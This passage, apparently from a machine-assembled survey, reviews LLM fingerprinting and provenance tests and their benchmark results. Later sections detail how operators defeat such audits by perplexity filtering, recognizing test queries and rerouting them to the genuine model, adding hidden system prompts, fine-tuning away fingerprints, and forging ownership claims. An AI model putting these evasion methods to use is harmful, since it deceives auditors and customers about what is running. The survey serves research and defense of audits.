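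| TRAP | Text replies to optimized gibberish | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| LLMmap | Text answers to chosen questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |

The first four AUCs come from Tong and colleagues, and the other figures come from tests on the full benchmark. Scores vary somewhat from run to run. *SELF* (2025) tests another weight-based method on 65 LeaFBench models. In that test, ICS found 88.8% of the derivatives at a 1% false positive rate, and every method missed one model whose makers had merged in a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

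Tong and colleagues also report the largest gap between the true and false positive rates at any threshold. For SeedPrints it was 0.992, at a threshold of about 0.01, so the test wrongly matched at most 0.8% of the unrelated pairs at that threshold. This is useful evidence because SeedPrints computes its p-values by comparison with random numbers, not real unrelated models. However, SeedPrints can't compare models whose vectors differ in length, and only the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families in this test have the same length. About four-fifths of the unrelated pairs combine different lengths, and Tong and colleagues don't explain how they scored these pairs. If all the errors fell among the remaining fifth, the false positive rate for those pairs could be as high as 4%.

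The unrelated pairs in LeaFBench may be easy to tell apart, judging by the results of the method that compares attention spread. It has the highest score there but did badly in Tong and colleagues' own experiments, where the decoys had a different seed but the same architecture and much of the same training data. A score above 0.8 counted as a match, and the method wrongly matched three of the four decoys, at 0.913, 0.916 and 0.950. An accused developer could reasonably ask for this kind of test, because an innocent rival may well have used a similar recipe.

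### Does it help that the input is meaningless?

If a question has a correct answer, two models may agree because both answer correctly. Meaningless input rules out this explanation but leaves others, such as a shared tokenizer, which may cause both models to fail on the same undertrained tokens. The methods that score best on LeaFBench compare weights directly and need no input.

LLMmap uses only a model's text answers to ordinary questions about general knowledge and about how the model handles sensitive requests. A small neural network converts the answers to a vector, which the examiner compares with the vectors of known models. LLMmap scored low on LeaFBench, which might suggest that ordinary questions work badly. It did especially badly when the source was a base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions. With the base version of Gemma 2 2B as the source, its AUC was 0.257,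 so unrelated models usually scored higher than true derivatives.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gets much better results from ordinary exam questions. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and chooses 40 for each source model.

1. They ask the source each question several times, moving the answer options around, and keep the questions for which it usually chooses the same option.
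2. They discard questions that the source answers correctly, since many models would give the same answer.
3. They discard questions on which the source only slightly prefers its choice, because fine-tuning could easily change it.
4. They favor questions on which an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake.
5. They put the 40 chosen questions to the suspect, again moving the options around, and count how often it makes the source's mistakes.

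In one example with Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the benchmark counts as unrelated, gave the same answer to 10, which is the average for random guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the instruction-tuned version and 21 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 and found 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. It needs the source model's logits to choose its questions, but only text from the suspect model. LLMmap had an AUC of 0.665 on the same pairs. LLMPrint, which checks whether a model favors one token over another after optimized gibberish, had an AUC of only 0.516, although its developers had reported detecting most derivatives. Zhang and colleagues think the other methods scored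 lower because the source and suspect models often received their prompts in different formats. When every model received plain text without a chat template, a method that compares next tokens had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965), though Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

This benchmark counts any two models from the same group as a related pair, so the suspect can be the source's parent or sibling. In seven of the 98 related pairs, the source is an instruction-tuned model and the suspect is the base model of its group. A match correctly shows that the two are related, but it can't mean that the base model's developer copied the instruction-tuned model, which came later.

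Stemma's results suggest that an input gives good evidence of a model's origin when unrelated models have no common reason to answer it the same way. Gibberish can meet this condition, but so can a sensible question that a model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way.

### Searching for a culprit

An owner who doesn't know who copied a model may test many suspects. Each additional test is another chance of a false match. If each unrelated model has a probability α of matching and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false match among m unrelated models is

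P = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

With a threshold of 0.01 and 58 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁸, or about 44%, if the tests are independent. With 455 models, it is 99%. But the tests are seldom independent, because many models belong to the same families. Depending on how the results are correlated, the chance for 58 models could be anywhere from 1% to 58%.

Suppose that exactly one of 59 models is a copy, and that the owner uses Stemma at the threshold that gave 1% false positives. On average, the test will flag 0.88 copies and 0.58 other models, so about 40% of its matches will be false. A match is much stronger evidence when the owner already had a separate reason to suspect that model and tested no others.

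The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 58 suspects, the threshold falls from 0.01 to about 0.00017. If the p-values are accurate, this keeps the probability of any false match at or below 1%, even if the tests are not independent. But it makes true descendants harder to detect. Meditron and CodeLlama both descend from Llama 2, but their SeedPrints p-values are above the new threshold, so the test would miss them. The correction also works only if the owner counts every model tested, including those that didn't match.

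### Choosing the unrelated models

A similarity score means little until the claimant shows how unrelated models score. TokenPrint's average similarity is 0.22 for unrelated models and 0.48 for models trained on the same data, so a score of 0.48 could reflect shared training data alone. The claimant should therefore compare the suspect model with models that a developer could plausibly have built independently, with a similar size and design, the same tokenizer if possible, and much of the same training data, including any public collections of text written by other models.

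The number of independent models matters too. The 1% false positive rate for Stemma is based on 672 unrelated pairs, so the threshold allows about six false matches. These pairs come from only seven groups of related models, and adding one group unusually similar to another could change the threshold considerably. Three of the groups are Qwen models with similar designs and training, which makes this a harder test than one with a different developer for every group. For the largest commercial models, a claimant may be unable to find enough comparable models.

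### Provenance sets

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* describes how to search a pool of candidate ancestors without testing each one separately. The examiner sends many prompts to the suspect model and all the candidates, then measures how much each candidate's output differs from the suspect's.

1. The examiner averages each candidate's distances and finds the candidate that is closest to the suspect relative to the rest of the pool.
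2. For each prompt, the examiner randomly shuffles the distances among the candidates and repeats the calculation. A thousand such shuffles show how close the closest candidate would be if the candidates did not differ.
3. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a candidate as close as the real one, the examiner moves the real one to the provenance set.
4. The examiner repeats the test on the remaining candidates and stops when none stands out.

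Suppose four candidates have average distances of 0.30, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64. The average for the pool is 0.54, so the first candidate is 0.24 closer than average and probably enters the set. The other three average 0.62, and the closest of them is only 0.02 below that, so the procedure may well stop there.

The method guarantees that, with enough prompts, the set will include every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It doesn't guarantee that the set will exclude other models, so an uninformative set containing all the candidates would satisfy the guarantee. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

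The shuffling limits false matches when the suspect has no ancestor in the pool and all the candidates are equally distant from it, but unrelated models rarely are. If the distances vary by about 0.3 from prompt to prompt, a difference of 0.02 is less than one standard error for 100 prompts but more than six for 10,000. With enough prompts, the procedure can identify as the ancestor an unrelated model that is only slightly closer than the others, perhaps because it was trained on similar data.

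A second theorem shows that the method will almost always find exactly the true ancestors if every ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated model. TokenPrint's results show that this condition can fail. The paper presents the sets of candidate ancestors as a first screening before more expensive checks, such as an expert's examination, which seems the right use for them.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

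In 2024, critics accused the Stanford students behind Llama3-V, a model for images and text, of copying MiniCPM. Part of the evidence was Llama3-V's answers about characters on ancient bamboo slips that had not been published. These questions were meaningful, but they were useful for the same reason as Stemma's. An unrelated model would have had little chance of giving the same answers.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the characters were really unavailable elsewhere. If they were unavailable, neither shared web data nor a shared tokenizer can explain a match. Matching mistakes would be stronger evidence than matching correct answers, because an expert in ancient writing could in principle have supplied the correct ones independently. The claimant would also need to show that other capable models fail on the same questions.

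Even then, the answers alone would not prove that Llama3-V contained MiniCPM's weights. Someone with pictures of the slips could have shown them to MiniCPM and trained a separate model on its replies. This seems unlikely for such an obscure subject, especially if the pictures were unpublished too, but only a comparison of the weights could rule it out. A seed-based test might not have helped, because Llama3-V, as its name suggests, used Meta's Llama 3. If the MiniCPM model did too, their language components would match because of Meta's weights. It would be more useful to compare the parts that MiniCPM's developers had added or changed.

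### A later accusation based on weights

Shao and colleagues mention a more recent case, in which several studies suggested in 2025 that the developers of a well-known open model had built it from Qwen2.5. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The evidence came from the weights instead of the model's answers. One study used the attention-spread method, which later wrongly matched three of Tong and colleagues' four decoys, so a high score is weak evidence unless the accuser also shows that independent models with a similar design and training recipe score low. Another looked for a mathematical transformation that would turn one model's weight matrices into the other's. Such a transformation would be more specific evidence of copying than a similar spread, because it would connect individual weights in the two models.

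Zhang and colleagues warn that a false match can cause legal or reputational harm. They say a Stemma score should not be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and recommend considering it alongside licenses, documentation and development records.

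## How a model's operator can defeat these tests

A developer who has copied a model has a motive to disguise it, and a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model has a motive to cheat on audits, but most of the studies assume that neither tries. Richardeau and colleagues assume in FLIPS that the operator doesn't try to detect the test and manipulate its result. Zhang and colleagues designed Stemma for a "non-adaptive" setting, in which the operator may know how the method works but doesn't know which questions were chosen, and doesn't filter them or alter the answers. Tong and colleagues state no such assumption, but they tested SeedPrints only against ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantization.

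Other studies assume some resistance from the operator. Tsai and colleagues assume that a thief may filter prompts or rewrite answers, but can't afford large-scale retraining and won't make changes that ruin the model. Bruckner describes three kinds of dishonest provider. An oblivious provider swaps the model without inspecting the traffic, a filtering provider recognizes published test questions and has the genuine model answer them, and an emulating provider imitates the genuine model's answers to any such question. Bruckner designed the test to catch the first two, and argues that good enough emulation would cost about as much as running the genuine model.

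That argument may be too optimistic, because the imitation has to cover only the kinds of question auditors ask. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a 2026 study, GhostPrint, which showed that fine-tuning can make a weaker model pass fingerprinting audits. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes with attacks that left the models useful.

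| What the operator controls | Countermeasure | Effect on the tests | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reject improbable prompts | Blocks all of RAFP's original prompts | Up to one prompt in 20 rejected |
| Inputs | Have the genuine model answer suspected tests | Depends on how many tests the operator recognizes | None beyond the substitution itself |
| Outputs | Return only text | Rules out SeedPrints and comparisons of logits | No access to token probabilities |
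| System prompt | Add hidden instructions | A made-up persona cuts Parikh's accuracy from 98% to 86% | Possible changes in tone or content |
| Weights | Train the model much further | Only 20% of RAFP's prompts still work on Meditron | Depends on the training |
| Weights | Distill into a model with a different seed | Should prevent a match in SeedPrints, though nobody has tested this directly | Often a weaker model |

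### Filtering out improbable prompts

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability of each token given those before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the writer had chosen each token at random from 20 options. If every token has a probability of 1/10,000, it is 10,000. RAFP's prompts have very high perplexity because the owner deliberately builds them from unlikely tokens.

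Tsai and colleagues tested whether an operator could block RAFP prompts by filtering out prompts with high perplexity. They calculated the perplexity of 1,000 natural prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and set the filter's limit at the 95th percentile, so it rejects about 5% of natural prompts by design. It also rejected every original RAFP prompt. An operator might be able to turn away fewer users by raising the limit. The perplexities of the RAFP prompts and 900 ordinary programming prompts were far apart, so a higher limit would probably still block the RAFP prompts.

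An owner can respond by searching for prompts that look more natural. Tsai and colleagues changed the search to minimize

−ln p(y | x) + λ PPL(x)

The first term is low when the prompt x reliably produces the recorded reply y, and the second is low when the prompt resembles ordinary text. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

| λ | Prompts that the filter rejects | Prompts that work on Llama 2 7B | Prompts that work after fine-tuning |
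|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original RAFP) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 60% |

The last two columns evidently ignore the filter, since the original prompts score 100% there even though the filter would block them all. At λ = 0.1, 80% of the prompts pass the filter and 80% work on the fine-tuned model, so between 60% and 80% do both. That is enough to identify a copy, because RAFP needs only one match. At λ = 0.3, slightly more prompts pass the filter, but fewer work on the fine-tuned model. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each comes from only ten prompts. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

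The trade-off arises because RAFP is designed to use prompts far from ordinary text, while a filter lets through only prompts close to it. The design is based on the expectation that, far from ordinary text, fine-tuning changes little and unrelated models have no reason to agree. The lower success rate after fine-tuning fits this explanation, although the search also found slightly worse prompts for the original model. Tsai and colleagues do not report testing the natural-looking prompts on unrelated models, so it is unclear whether making prompts look natural causes more false matches.

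Perplexity filtering offers little protection against requests for a random number or a one-word answer, which are already in plain English.

### Recognizing a test and rerouting it

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognize specially constructed queries and send them to the model it claims to serve. The auditor would then get answers from that model while everyone else got answers from a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) includes this kind of provider in its threat model.

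Rerouting appeals to a dishonest provider because mistakes do little harm. A filter's mistakes annoy customers, but a provider that takes an ordinary request for a test just gives the customer the model they paid for. If it sends 5% of ordinary requests to the genuine model as a precaution, it still saves money on the other 95%.

An operator can easily notice repeated questions. Bruckner's survey asked each question up to 30 times, and 13.4% of its requests produced a cache hit, meaning that the provider's software matched the start of the prompt to an earlier one and reused the calculation. Cache hits don't affect the answers, but they show that ordinary serving software already keeps track of repeated text. Bruckner also looked for services that replayed whole stored answers, which would have distorted the results, and found no sign of any.

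Even imperfect recognition can badly mislead an auditor. Zhang, Zhang and Qin estimate the share of requests that a substitute answers by counting answers that would be unusual for the genuine model:

estimated share = (f − a) / (q − a)

Suppose the share of unusual answers is a = 2% from the genuine model and q = 42% from the substitute. A provider uses the substitute for all its customers, but recognizes 90% of the test queries and answers those with the genuine model. The share of unusual answers the auditor sees is then f = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 42% = 6%. The auditor therefore estimates that the substitute handles (f − a)/(q − a) = (6 − 2)/(42 − 2) = 10% of queries, although it handles 100% of customers' queries. The number of queries needed to detect a substitute is roughly inversely proportional to the estimated share, so the auditor needs about ten times as many as if the provider recognized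 none. If the provider recognizes every test query, the auditor cannot detect the substitute, however many queries it sends.

A provider could also recognize FLIPS's request for random symbols and answer it with a proper random-number generator. Richardeau and colleagues reply that this would be conspicuous, because the NIST tests check for true randomness and language models usually fall short of it. They add that a regulator could store any recognizable substitute in the database as another instance. This is a good answer to a provider that uses a perfect generator, but it doesn't help if the provider sends the request to the approved instance, whose answers would match the database because they are genuine. Richardeau and colleagues acknowledge that such rerouting is an open problem for every method that relies on specific queries.

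### Hidden instructions

An operator can add a system prompt without retraining the model, and even a harmless one can interfere with a test. When Parikh used two answers to each of 20 questions, telling the models "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." lowered the identification rate from 90% to 74%. Parikh also cites a study by Chen and colleagues that used short structured outputs to detect copies. A one-sentence instruction about tone cut the detection score in that study from 0.978 to 0.547. An instruction written to defeat the test could have a larger effect.

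Telling a model to avoid nonsense is less effective. Tsai and colleagues tried two such system prompts, one of which told the model to refuse if its answer might be nonsensical, but RAFP's success rate remained high. Stemma also remained accurate across 91 combinations of models and ordinary settings, finding 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

Hidden prompts can also make a test reject an honest provider. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the rank-based test made this mistake in 53% of cases, and model equality testing made it even more often. A dishonest provider that fails a test can therefore plausibly blame its system prompt. Retrieving outside documents and using software tools can cause mismatches too, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* acknowledges that a consistency test alone can't distinguish these from model substitution.

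Added text that shows up in billing records is not evidence of cheating either, and it can be long. Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter. The bill counted 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. From the second request on, 1,152 of Grok's tokens came from a cache, so most of the extra text was the same each time. Parikh could not see the text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

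### Changing the answers or the weights

An operator's simplest defense against white-box tests such as SeedPrints is to return only text. Rewriting that text is a less certain defense against the remaining tests. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested paraphrasing on three models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and the replies that instructional fingerprinting had trained into them remained detectable in all three. Rewriting every answer also takes extra computation and may make ordinary answers worse.

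Further training can be more effective. In the same study, LoRA fine-tuning on chat data erased the instructional fingerprints from the two smaller models and left 40% of them in the largest. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that distillation or fine-tuning aimed at the fingerprints could erase them.

Tsai and colleagues nevertheless argue that erasing the fingerprints without knowing the prompts is practically impossible, because an attacker who trained the model on random improbable prompts would need about 2.7 × 10¹⁰⁵ of them for a 1% chance of including all ten fingerprint prompts. But the attacker doesn't need the exact prompts, because training on one prompt also changes the replies to others. Their lemma relies on improbable text being rare in the fine-tuning data. If all of it were improbable, ρ(τ) would be 1, and in the earlier numerical example the most that a single step could change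 the log-probability of a reply would rise from 0.024 to at least 0.1 nats. The calculation doesn't rule out such an attack, though it doesn't prove that one would work.

SeedPrints is harder to defeat by ordinary training, since it still detected CodeLlama's ancestry after 500 billion further tokens. It may be more vulnerable to reparameterization, which rewrites the weights without changing what the model computes. This cannot affect a test that uses only text, but SeedPrints feeds the same raw vectors into both models. If one model's internal dimensions have been reordered, those vectors may no longer be equivalent inputs. Tong and colleagues did not test this, and an examiner who suspected it could try to match up the dimensions first.

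Distilling the model into another with its own seed should also defeat SeedPrints, but the operator has to pay for the training and may end up with a weaker model. A developer who only wants to hide the subject of a fine-tune can more cheaply mix unrelated text into the training data, which often weakens the traces.

### Claiming someone else's model

A dishonest accuser can abuse the same tests. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes an accuser who trains a set of independent models and uses them to craft evidence that also matches unrelated models. *FIT-Print* (2025) divides such an attack into three stages. The accuser generates fingerprints that transfer to other models, registers them, and later claims ownership of an independently trained model. Existing fingerprinting methods were vulnerable to this attack in the paper's experiments. The registration is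 genuine and predates the accusation, so checking its date doesn't expose the fraud.

A prior commitment, such as RAFP's published hashes, can prevent an accuser from reporting only the prompts that support the accusation. Suppose an accuser tries 10,000 prompts on a rival's model, and 1% of them happen to draw the same reply as the accuser's own model. The accuser could present those 100 matches and leave out the rest. Only a commitment made before the rival released its model rules this out, because the accuser could not yet have known which prompts would match. A judge should therefore check that the commitment predates the suspect model's release, not just the accusation.

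Committing to prompts early doesn't rule out prompts that many models answer alike, so RAFP's verifier also tests the prompts on unrelated models. The judge should choose those models, because an accuser could pick ones known not to match.

Fingerprints that an attacker plants on web pages are harder to expose, because a model trained on those pages may really give the reply, and the attacker's commitment will be older than the model. If other developers' models learned the reply from the same pages, they would give it too, which would reveal the trick. But if only one model learned it, comparing that model with unrelated ones would seem to support the attacker's claim.

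Tsai and colleagues' simulation gives a rough idea of how many copies of the pair an attacker must plant. Developers of large models often use each document only once, so the minimum is roughly the number of training steps the model needs to learn the pair. Tsai and colleagues recommend using long fingerprints and removing duplicates from training data. Long fingerprints are harder to plant, but an attacker can still plant them. Removing duplicates helps only if the software recognizes the copies, and an attacker could disguise them by surrounding each one with different text.

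Xiong, Wu and colleagues argue in *iSeal* (2025) that fingerprints found in an unmodified model are inherently open to forgery, because anyone who can query the model can extract similar features and claim them. Their alternative is a watermark that depends on a secret key kept outside the model. The owner trains the model to respond correctly to messages encoded with the key, and registers it with an authority before any dispute. An accuser without the key can't produce the same evidence.

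### What defenders can do

Keeping the test questions secret prevents an operator from preparing for them, but each use may reveal them. *iSeal* describes how a thief could learn a prompt and its reply during a legal dispute and share them with others, who then train their copies to answer differently. An owner therefore needs a supply of unused prompts. Parikh suggests a secret, rotating reserve of questions for audits, but has not tested it against a provider that tries to cheat. Randomly chosen sets of 40 questions identified the right model 89% to 94% of the time, which suggests that new questions might work about as well as the published ones. Ten selected questions with two answers each identified 81% of models, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. Selecting the best questions therefore allows a shorter test, but a short, fixed list is also easier for an operator to learn.

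Varying the wording makes the questions even harder to recognize. Bruckner proposes rephrasing them for every audit and mixing them with ordinary traffic, but leaves for later work whether rewording changes the answers. An auditor could avoid relying on stable answers by also sending each new wording to the trusted reference, though this requires more queries. Varied wording does not protect against a provider that recognizes any request for a random choice.

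The rank-based test uses prompts that resemble real users' requests and sends each one only once. It needs log-probabilities from the reference model, which some developers do not provide. Wang and colleagues' test sends requests that look like everyday use of software tools, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. But it repeats each of its 20 requests 50 times, which a provider could notice. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* avoids strange trigger phrases by tying the mark to the meaning of a request. The mark survived every attack in the study, including paraphrasing and system prompts chosen to suppress it, but an owner has to insert it before releasing the model.

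An examiner with access to the weights can run the model directly, which avoids prompt filters, hidden instructions and rerouted queries. The operator could still hand over one set of weights and serve another. Bruckner and Parikh both cite a proposal by Cai, Shi and colleagues to use trusted hardware, which could certify what is running on the provider's machines. The provider would have to agree to install it, and the certificate would show which weights the service runs but not whose model they came from.
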